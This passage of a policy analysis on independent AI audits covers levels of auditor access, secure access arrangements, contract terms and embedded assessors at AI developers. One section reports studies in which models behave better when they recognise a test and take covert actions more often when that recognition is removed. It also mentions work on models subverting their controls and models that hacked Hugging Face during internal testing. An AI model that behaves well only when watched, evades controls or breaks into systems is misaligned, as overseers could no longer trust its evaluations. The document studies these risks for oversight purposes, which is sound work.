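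### Requiring a profession that barely exists

Critics object that these laws demand standards and experts that don't exist yet. At a hearing on AB 1405, reported by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" and said a registry without objective standards would lead to audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) is more sympathetic to outside assessment but concedes that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

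California's legislation supports the critics. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission write standards for assessing AI models, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law has criteria for choosing auditors but no such commission. The timing is also awkward, because Arkwell's first Illinois audit is due starting the day California's criteria are due, a year before the registry opens.

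Supporters of early legislation have several replies. At the same hearing, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits with audited accounts and called the bill "a good first step". King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, prefers licensing verifiers to writing technical standards into law, because methods can then change as models do. The FRONTIER Act also wouldn't require developers to hire a verifier before one is available. The largest developers would have at least a year to hire one, starting when the government first licensed a verifier with room for a client. The EU Code similarly makes an exception for developers whose search fails.

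Financial auditing gives some support to each side. In 1933 the US Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies selling shares to the public, but the accounting profession didn't adopt its generally accepted auditing standards until 1948. In between, auditors of the drug company McKesson & Robbins missed about $19 million in invented assets, partly because they had not inspected the inventory or contacted the supposed customers. The required audits created demand for better methods, but investors relied on weak audits for years.

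Nobody seems to have published a count of qualified frontier auditors, so the size of the shortage is uncertain. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly official report on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity and their independence. Illinois may need quite few auditors. If ten developers each needed eight specialists for three months, they would need twenty person-years of work a year in total. Finding specialists with no recent ties to those companies is harder, because the companies have been hiring the same people.

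The objection is therefore strongest against audits of adequacy, where the auditor needs a defensible view of how safe a frontier model should be. It is much weaker against the Illinois audit, because checking whether a company did what it wrote down is a familiar task. A hiring tool is even easier to audit because the tests are cheap and the harm is measurable.

### The scope for Shortlister 1.3

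Halvern and Pellam agree on these terms before any testing starts:

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| System | Shortlister 1.3, running on one named version of Arkwell's model |
| Questions | Does it rank women, part-time workers or people with long career gaps below otherwise similar applicants? Would Pellam notice if a later update did? |
| Criteria | Women-to-men selection ratio of at least 0.80 at the point where Halvern's recruiters stop reading; part-time work or a career gap costs no more than two points; Pellam calculates every customer's ratio each quarter |
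| Not covered | Ethnicity and disability; Halvern's final hiring decisions; Arkwell's model outside Shortlister |
| Selection | Halvern picks from three candidates who have done no other work for Pellam |
| Fee | Fixed; Pellam pays half at the start and half on delivery, whatever the result |
| Changes | The auditor may add tests and criteria; neither company may remove any |
| Delivery | Both companies receive the report on the same day |
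| Expiry | When Pellam changes Shortlister or the model version |

The two questions call for different skills, so the auditor may need a partner. Because Pellam set the 0.80 floor itself, the auditor needs the right to add criteria. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for frontier audits, where a company could otherwise choose the measures on which it does best.

Excluding ethnicity and disability is a weakness. Halvern accepts it because Pellam has too little data to test either properly, and asks the auditor to state this on the first page of the report. Arkwell's model is excluded because Pellam cannot give an auditor more access to it than Pellam's own licence allows.

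## Deciding how much of the system the auditor may see

The terms for the Shortlister 1.3 audit specify what the auditor must find out, but not how much access Pellam must give. The Illinois act's conditions for Arkwell's yearly audit don't cover access either. Auditors with too little access can only report that nothing went wrong in the few tests they could run, but full access may expose trade secrets that have no bearing on their questions.

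### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses three terms from software testing (black-box, grey-box and white-box) and adds "outside-the-box" for the material around a system.

| Access | What the auditor can touch | What the auditor can settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Whether this version does something the auditor thought to test | Why it does so, and what it does with inputs nobody tried |
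| Grey-box | Also some internals or settings, such as the probability of each possible next word | How likely an output is, even one too rare to turn up in a small sample | How the model arrived at those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations and architecture | Whether the model holds certain information internally, and how it behaves once someone alters it | What the developer knew, and whether staff follow procedures |
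| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, internal test results, staff accounts | What the developer knew, chose and checked | How the finished system behaves |

For a black-box test of Shortlister, the auditor could repeat Pellam's paired-application test for part-time work. If the score differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 10 points, testing 25 pairs would measure the average penalty to within about four points either way, which is too imprecise to check the two-point limit that Halvern and Pellam agreed. With 400 pairs, the margin would fall to about one point.

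Grey-box access can save many queries. Suppose Arkwell's model answers "yes" 3% of the time to a question where it should always answer "no". An auditor who sees only the answers must ask the question about 1,100 times to measure that rate to within one percentage point. If Arkwell reveals the probabilities, the auditor can see the 3% after asking once. The saving is smaller for long answers, because a model can express the same thing in many ways.

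In a white-box test, the auditor might check whether Shortlister can still distinguish women from men after Pellam has removed the names. The auditor records the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an application, and trains a small classifier, or probe, to predict each applicant's sex from them. If no probe beats chance, the tool is unlikely to be using sex or anything closely tied to it. A successful probe doesn't show that the tool uses sex, since a model can hold information without using it. Casper and colleagues suggest the same approach for checking whether a chatbot panders to users' politics.

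Outside-the-box evidence often helps an auditor decide where to look. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts. The change amplified emotional content, but Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, when its data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the ranking formula might have questioned the weighting earlier, but could not have proved its effect from the formula alone. Likewise, models trained on the same data with the same method can differ in accuracy and fairness.

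Writers define the levels of access differently. Casper and colleagues count the right to fine-tune a model as white-box access, while later work counts most fine-tuning as grey-box. A contract should therefore list each item the auditor will get instead of relying on these labels.

### Access to "aspects of" a system

The phrase "aspects of" in paragraph 109 of the treaty's Explanatory Report allows access to be partial in at least three ways.

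Access can be limited to some components. With Shortlister, for example, Pellam can open its own code and data to the auditor but not Arkwell's model. The companies' written agreement under Article 25(4) gives Pellam some leverage to ask for more access.

Access can also be limited in time. An auditor who examined Shortlister 1.1 in December 2028 would have missed the part-time penalty, which version 1.2 introduced a month later. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only after release, as users and data change. They want auditing to continue as long as a system is in use.

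Finally, a company can restrict what the auditor may test for, for example by allowing tests for bias but not for security. All of these limits can be reasonable, but readers need to know about them. A developer that let someone query one safety filter for an afternoon could truthfully say that an independent auditor had access to aspects of its system. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used.

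### The argument that queries are not enough

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside evaluators of the leading closed models had only queried them and read limited documents such as model cards. Some developers wanted to keep access limited. Google, lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

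Much of the case for white-box access concerns rare failures. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even 30,000 conversations without a failure would show only that the rate is probably below one in 10,000, and only if the test conversations resemble real ones. An auditor with white-box access can use the model's internals to guide the search for inputs that make it fail, which usually finds more failures with less effort.

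Query results can also be misleading. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors can't rely on a language model's explanations of its decisions either, because the explanations often don't match how the model reached those decisions.

The paper reviews earlier research and doesn't compare audits done with different levels of access. Many of its examples come from image classifiers and openly available models, so they are better evidence of what white-box methods can do than of how much a typical audit would gain from them.

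Cen and Alur, by contrast, argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit and has advantages over the alternatives. Auditors test the system that is actually on sale, they can use the same test on different products, and the developer doesn't have to reveal how its system works. Cen and Alur accept that auditors can't learn from queries what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and that they often need more access. But they think auditors rarely need access to the whole development process.

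The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. An auditor can show that a fault exists with one convincing set of outputs, but showing that a fault doesn't exist means ruling out inputs nobody has tried, and queries alone can't do that without extra assumptions. Those assumptions are fairly safe for Shortlister, because job applications resemble one another and the auditor can use thousands of real ones. They are much weaker for a model that people use for almost anything.

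### Models that recognise tests

Recent models sometimes behave differently when they appear to recognise a test, which undermines one of Cen and Alur's arguments. They wrote that staff in a hiring department could change their behaviour during an audit, whereas the results of querying an AI system were "guaranteed" to match its behaviour in practice. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) names models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whose written reasoning included speculation about being in a test.

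Apollo Research and OpenAI jointly examined whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. They edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it then took covert actions. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers made these changes deliberately, the results are good evidence that recognising a test causes some of the better behaviour. The rates come from tests, so they don't measure how often o3 misbehaves in ordinary use.

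An auditor with only black-box access could not have run this experiment, because it requires editing a model's reasoning. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so reading its reasoning isn't enough. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, in which probes of the activations found unspoken signs of test recognition at a rate of 6.5%. The model mentioned being tested in only 0.8% of cases. Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns linked to test recognition in two models, and some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common. These are a developer's findings about its own models, and outsiders would need similar access to check them.

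Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to get three things when they assess whether people could lose control of a model:

- the raw written reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the model's tools, and the activations;
- the use of any method the company has for making a model treat a test as real;
- the same access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

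The last of these is the most practical, because nobody has to agree on a list in advance. If Arkwell's own staff needed the activations to reach their conclusion, an auditor who has to confirm it probably needs them too.

Apollo Research's business is testing models, so it would benefit from these changes. The research in favour of deeper access comes from fewer people than the number of papers suggests. Stephen Casper co-wrote three of the main papers, and Apollo Research prepared its recommendations with AVERI, the organisation of *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author. The strongest evidence is the o3 experiment, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about policy.

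### What "appropriate" access means in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code doesn't specify what this means in practice. The Code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". The standard should therefore rise as access improves.

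Charnock and colleagues surveyed published evaluation reports, existing standards and research on open models, and consulted experts. They sorted what they found into three access levels (AL1 to AL3), each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level and matching standard in the Code | Access to the model | Information | Time before release | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Queries, including to versions without refusals; visible reasoning; safety filters on or off | Sensitive topics in the training data; safeguards; the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
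| AL2, "the state of the art" | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, sampling settings, filter responses | How the company ran its own tests; tool settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3, "more innovative" | Activations, gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output), full access to the filters | Full internal reports; detailed make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

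Practice has fallen short of even the lowest level. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while the Code treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. Both models came out in 2025, before the EU could enforce its rules on models.

The levels are based on reasoning, and nobody has measured how many more problems evaluators find at AL2 than at AL1. Charnock and colleagues claim that AL2 is already the state of the art, citing companies that have offered fine-tuning, probabilities or details of safeguards. These examples come from different arrangements over several years, so a developer could reply that nobody has yet offered everything in AL2 at once. Charnock and colleagues believe that AL2 is within frontier companies' reach, but acknowledge that they could judge only from public information.

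Apollo Research would go further and include activations in the default access whenever an evaluator can reasonably suspect that a model recognises tests. Four months earlier, Charnock and colleagues had classed full access to activations as beyond the state of the art. Apollo Research suggests that governments could issue guidelines to settle how much access is appropriate. Until they do, a signatory can defend almost any level between AL1 and AL3 as appropriate, as long as it can explain why that level suits the model's risks.

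### Time, queries and other terms

Even with deep access, an auditor may learn little if there is too little time. Charnock and colleagues find that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. During a longer audit, the developer may change the model before release, so the contract should let the auditor repeat the most important tests on the final version.

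A limit on queries can restrict an audit as much as a deadline can. Shortlister's auditor has to check three traits (sex, part-time work and career gaps) with 400 pairs of applications for each, or 2,400 applications in total. Running each application five times to average out random variation takes 12,000 queries. If Pellam allows 500 queries a day, the tests take 24 days.

An auditor of a frontier model also needs access to the right versions of it. When a model refuses a dangerous request, evaluators can't tell from the refusal whether it could have helped. They therefore ask for a version without refusals to measure what the model can do, and for the public version to measure how well the safeguards work. The Code supports this request because its definition of "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards.

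Visible reasoning helps an auditor tell whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it, but it is not reliable, as Google's accidental training penalty showed. The right to fine-tune the model matters most when customers can fine-tune it too, because further training can restore abilities that safety training had only hidden.

Internal test results let an auditor concentrate on what the company missed. But a company can disclose very little and still claim to have shared its results. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. That is better than nothing, but METR could not learn from it how OpenAI had tested the model or how close the results were to a threshold.

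Interviews are the easiest addition to most audits. Brundage and colleagues list them alongside board minutes, decision logs, approval emails and the chance to sit in on meetings. At Pellam, an auditor would probably have had to talk to staff to learn that nobody was calculating customers' selection ratios.

One kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators may struggle to find a hidden trigger through queries even if they have the full training data, and that extra documents are almost useless when the deadline is too short to read them.

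### Why developers want to give less

Two industry documents argue for limits on assessors' access. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, recommends providing "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. It would vary access with the purpose of the assessment. An assessor who repeats the developer's tests needs the methods, the results and perhaps the model, while one who designs new tests needs more time with the model. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an undated industry position paper, objected to a draft of the Code that called for "non-restrictive" access. It said this went far beyond existing norms, under which selected assessors work with security and confidentiality restrictions. The final Code calls for appropriate access instead.

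The most serious worry is theft of Arkwell's weights, because whoever copied them would have the whole product and could remove its safeguards. Arkwell could also lose trade secrets if it shared detailed probability outputs, from which a skilled outsider can sometimes work out parts of a model's design. An auditor who works for several developers might unintentionally carry ideas between them. Some records, such as transcripts of tests on biological weapons, are dangerous in themselves.

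Evaluators reply that they can do much of this work without having a copy of the weights, through a restricted connection to the developer's servers or on the developer's premises, under contracts that penalise leaks. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Other industries have accepted similar scrutiny. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) cites EU audits of very large online platforms, where auditors can see source code and all relevant data.

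These replies are convincing for fine-tuning, probabilities and most documents, but weaker for the weights of the most capable models, because a single theft could do lasting damage that no contractual penalty would undo.

Cost is another objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit relying heavily on the company's own information costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that a deeper one lasting several months costs $1 million or more. Arkwell could afford $1 million, which is 0.05% of its yearly revenue. It may have more trouble sparing engineers to set up the access and answer questions in the weeks before a release.

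### Whether white-box methods yield enough

A developer might also doubt that auditors would learn much from examining a model's internals. Casper and colleagues, who favour white-box access, concede that methods for interpreting internals are imperfect and that thoroughly analysing large models remains an unsolved problem. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that white-box methods had proved most useful on open models and that outside evaluators had not yet piloted them on closed ones.

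The figure of 6.5% for unspoken test recognition is hard to check because nobody can independently tell when a model has really recognised a test. Suppose 200 of 10,000 transcripts involve real recognition. A probe that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 180 transcripts correctly and 490 wrongly. The measured rate would be 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the flags would be false. Anthropic's probes may be much more accurate than this invented one, but an auditor would need to establish that before relying on them.

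Experiments that change a model's internals are more convincing than probes. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns linked to test recognition, misbehaviour increased, which is evidence that those patterns affected behaviour, even if "test recognition" is the wrong label for them. But suppressing them might have disturbed something else in the model, so a careful auditor would also suppress unrelated patterns and compare the results.

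Doubts about interpretability methods apply to only part of what white-box access offers. An auditor can fine-tune a model, or use its internals to search for failures, without understanding how it works. The weakness of these methods is therefore a poor reason to refuse deeper access altogether, though it is a good reason to distrust an auditor who declares a model honest after looking inside it.

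### Matching the access to the question

Auditors can avoid much of this argument by starting from their questions and asking for the least access that would answer each one.

| System | Audit question | Least access that answers it | Why less would not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlister | Does version 1.3 mark down part-time work? | Black-box, with about 400 matched pairs | With far fewer pairs, chance could hide a two-point penalty |
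| Shortlister | Is the selection ratio in the technical file correct? | Black-box access to the stored version, plus the original test applications and settings | Different applications would give a different ratio |
| Shortlister | Does a penalty come from Pellam's training data or from Arkwell's model? | Pellam's training records, plus black-box runs with and without Pellam's fine-tuning | Shortlister's scores combine both influences |
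| Shortlister | Would Pellam notice a faulty update? | Outside-the-box: the quarterly ratios and staff interviews | The tool's outputs reveal nothing about who checks them |
| Arkwell's model | Did Arkwell run its cyberattack test before every release? | Outside-the-box: dated test reports, release records and interviews | A new test can't prove that an old one took place |
| Arkwell's model | Can the model break into three of ten simulated networks? | Black-box access to a version without refusals, with tools and enough time | A refusal would look like inability |
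| Arkwell's model | Could customers restore abilities that safety training had hidden? | Fine-tuning rights | The unmodified model may never show them |
| Arkwell's model | Does it behave well only when it recognises a test? | The right to edit its reasoning, plus white-box access for unspoken recognition | Its outputs could look the same either way |

The auditor needs the activations only for the last question, and may not reach a firm answer even with them. Half of the questions can be answered with documents, data or interviews, which are much less dangerous to share than weights. Shortlister's auditor can work without white-box access, but needs Arkwell to allow test runs of its model without Pellam's fine-tuning.

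If Arkwell refuses, the auditor should report that the question about the source of the penalty is unanswered and give Arkwell's reason. If a company has no adequate justification for refusing, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as auditing standards in other fields allow, so that a developer can't improve its report by withholding evidence.

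## Giving access safely and agreeing its terms

Suppose Arkwell agrees to let Shortlister's auditor run its model without Pellam's fine-tuning. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the model for this, and Arkwell would be unwise to send one. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the leak as an example of accidental exposure.

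### Four ways to give access without a copy

The simplest method is a special programming interface. Arkwell keeps the model on its own servers and gives the auditor a key to functions that ordinary customers lack, such as word probabilities or a version without refusals. This protects the weights from direct copying, but someone who steals the key could still train an imitation on the model's answers. Arkwell can also log every query and work out what the auditor is looking for. The auditor has to trust that the interface uses the model on sale, although the auditor can send the same inputs through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers.

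Supervised work on the developer's premises protects against lost laptops and copied files, so the developer can safely show auditors more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research institute GovAI, makes this argument for placing assessors inside companies. But auditors may have to work without their own tools, and employees may speak less freely when a manager is nearby.

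With a secure computing environment, code goes in and only approved results come out:

1. The auditor writes a test and tries it on a public model.
2. Arkwell checks the code for attempts to copy the weights.
3. The code runs next to the weights in a sealed environment. Some environments use special hardware that encrypts data even during processing and can prove which code it ran.
4. A reviewer checks the results and releases them.

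Limiting the volume of results strongly protects against theft of the weights. If Arkwell's weights take up two terabytes and the environment releases ten megabytes a day, copying them out would take about 550 years. Ten megabytes is still enough for more than a million words of results. But the auditor has to correct mistakes without seeing what went wrong, and if each review takes a day, a script that needs eight corrections takes eight days to fix. Arkwell's reviewers could also hold back an embarrassing result. The two sides should therefore agree on the grounds for blocking results and keep a list of everything blocked.

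Developers can release documents in stages, first an index and then the full text of whatever the auditor requests. This limits how many secrets leave the company, but the auditor can't request a document that is missing from the index. Document-based reviews can still be fairly thorough. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received unredacted internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

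### The Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for a task force at RUSI, a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. The framework covers closed frontier models and matches measures to each of these risks, except manipulation:

| Risk | Meaning | Matched measures include |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Someone obtains a working copy of the model | Sealed environments, session logs, screening of staff, duties to destroy data |
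| Reconstruction | Someone learns enough to build a similar model | Interfaces limited to the task, review of query patterns |
| Manipulation | Someone alters the model itself | None listed |
| Jailbreak | Someone gets around the safeguards | Isolated fine-tuning, time limits, agreed disclosure |
| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model to do real harm | Vetting, rapid disclosure to the developer, protection for good-faith research |
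| Exposure | Sensitive material leaks by accident | Sealed environments, training, duties to report leaks |
| Credentials | Someone steals the auditor's login | Hardware security keys, minimum privileges, a security check of the auditor |
| Persistence | Access stays open after the work ends | Automatic expiry, a checklist for closing accounts |

The matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk (H = high, M = medium, L = low, dash = not applicable).

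| Access to | Theft | Reconstr. | Manip. | Jailbreak | Weapon. | Exposure | Credent. | Persist. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | M | L | – | H | M | L | M | M |
| Model internals, read | H | M | – | M | M | H | M | – |
| Model internals, write | M | – | H | H | H | M | M | H |
| Configuration | – | – | L | M | – | M | M | M |
| Training data | – | H | M | L | M | H | M | – |
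| Evaluation data and results | – | M | L | M | L | H | M | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | M | – | – | – | H |
| Computing infrastructure | M | L | M | L | M | M | H | H |

A high rating means an attack would be much harder without this kind of access. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is, or how much risk a developer adds by giving an auditor that access. For example, queries rate high for jailbreaks, but any paying customer can send queries, so an auditor with ordinary query access adds almost no risk.

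Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some are debatable. They leave the credentials cell blank for tools and connections, although their earlier table links that access to stolen credentials. The lack of measures against manipulation is also odd, because they consider write access the riskiest kind. Arkwell could reduce that risk by letting the auditor modify a separate copy on Arkwell's servers and deleting that copy afterwards, so that no change reaches customers.

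The cell for queries and stolen credentials is rated medium, but a developer can change that rating to suit the model that a key gives access to. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes that the thieves saw no sensitive information. Arkwell's Illinois auditor, however, will have a key to a version that doesn't refuse requests and might help anyone who has the key to attack a network, so a high rating would be more appropriate for that key.

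Arkwell can check the auditor's security before issuing the key, tie the key to a hardware device, and limit it to the functions the test needs. It can also watch for unusual activity, require the auditor to report a theft within 24 hours, and set the key to expire when the audit ends.

Arkwell could add a query limit. Without one, a thief sending one query a second throughout a four-week audit could send 2.4 million. If Arkwell allows 2,000 queries in any 24 hours and cancels a stolen key within a day, the thief gets at most 2,000. But an auditor who needs 30,000 queries would then need fifteen days to send them. A limit of 5,000 would cut this to six days and give a thief at most 3,000 more queries, which is probably a sensible trade.

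### Terms to settle in advance

Arkwell and its Illinois auditor could agree on these terms before anyone gets a key:

| Term | Possible agreement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Compliance with the audited section of the Illinois act. The auditor may ask for more access, and Arkwell gives written reasons for any refusal |
| Duration | Four weeks, plus two days to repeat important tests if the model changes |
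| Named people | Six auditors. Arkwell may reject a person only for security reasons or a conflict of interest |
| Confidentiality | Covers Arkwell's secrets, but not the terms of access or reports to authorities |
| Ownership | The auditor owns its findings and working papers; Arkwell owns its data |
| Publication | Arkwell has ten working days to correct factual errors, and no veto |
| Redaction | Only on the grounds in the act. The auditor may state what kind of evidence is missing and whether its conclusions depend on it |
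| Dangerous discoveries | The auditor tells a named person at Arkwell within 24 hours, and the authorities if lives are in danger. Nobody publishes the method before a fix or a fixed date |
| Good-faith testing | Arkwell won't sue the auditors or close their accounts over tests within the scope, even if the tests break its ordinary terms of use |

The publication term is needed because the Illinois clause requires the developer to publish the report but doesn't give the auditor the right to publish it. A fixed period for comments also prevents open-ended delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A short delay for a security flaw is reasonable, but there is rarely a good reason to delay a finding that the company skipped a test.

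The Illinois General Assembly's act requires developers, not auditors, to report critical safety incidents. An auditor could still report one as a member of the public unless a confidentiality clause forbids it, which is why the exception for authorities matters. The act also makes early testing easier, because giving a third party a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. Arkwell can therefore give its auditor an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report.

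### When security rules defeat the audit

The Illinois act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. But the developer may restrict note taking and copying, stop the auditor from keeping or removing materials, and require confidentiality and on-premise review. It may do so only to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The act doesn't specify how strict these restrictions may be.

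Most of these rules are tolerable one at a time, but some combinations aren't. An auditor checking whether Arkwell tested all ten models it released in a year has to match ten release records with the test reports. This takes an afternoon with a page of notes. An auditor who is allowed to read only one document at a time, without taking notes, could easily miss a release with no matching test.

An auditor who is banned from keeping anything has nothing to support the report if the Attorney General questions it two years later. The same clause requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards. These normally call for records that another experienced auditor could follow, so a complete ban on notes would make it very hard to comply with the clause. The legislature evidently expected auditors to have notes, because it exempted any that reach the state from freedom-of-information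 requests.

Arkwell could solve most of this by storing the auditor's notes on its premises in encrypted form, with the auditor holding the only key. The auditor could reread them there but not take them away. If Arkwell refuses, the auditor should state in the report which conclusions it couldn't support, or decline the job.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the second half of 2026, two frontier developers agreed to give independent assessors access, although no law required it. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots for Apollo Research,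 Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, describes its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Сизов (2026) reports Anthropic's terms on publication in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
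| Scope | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams; employees encouraged to share information | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models |
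| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Comment on limits | METR may say whether it considers a redaction justified | Transluce may say whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and will list the access it asked for and was refused |

Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether training encourages models to subvert their controls, whether tests can bring out this behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

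In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors. He thinks the pilot plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under a White House accord on outside evaluation, but not Altman's promise.

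The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction on Transluce. The models that hacked Hugging Face in July were in internal testing. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an unreleased model, it could not tell the public, though it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

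### The first findings

The most substantial results so far come from METR's work at Anthropic. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

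Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, whereas the terms it announced in October limit redactions to narrow categories. The report is a poor guide to how those terms will work, and METR doesn't seem to have published an assessment under them yet. The OpenAI pilots don't seem to have produced any reports either.

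METR could disclose that there had been redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would help. Cotra (2026) had raised this worry in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She wants evidence to be public, rather than for people to rely on experts' private judgement, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

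METR's access did allow it to test one of Anthropic's public claims. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

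### Can an embedded assessor stay independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. As evidence of closeness, Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't remove these examiners.

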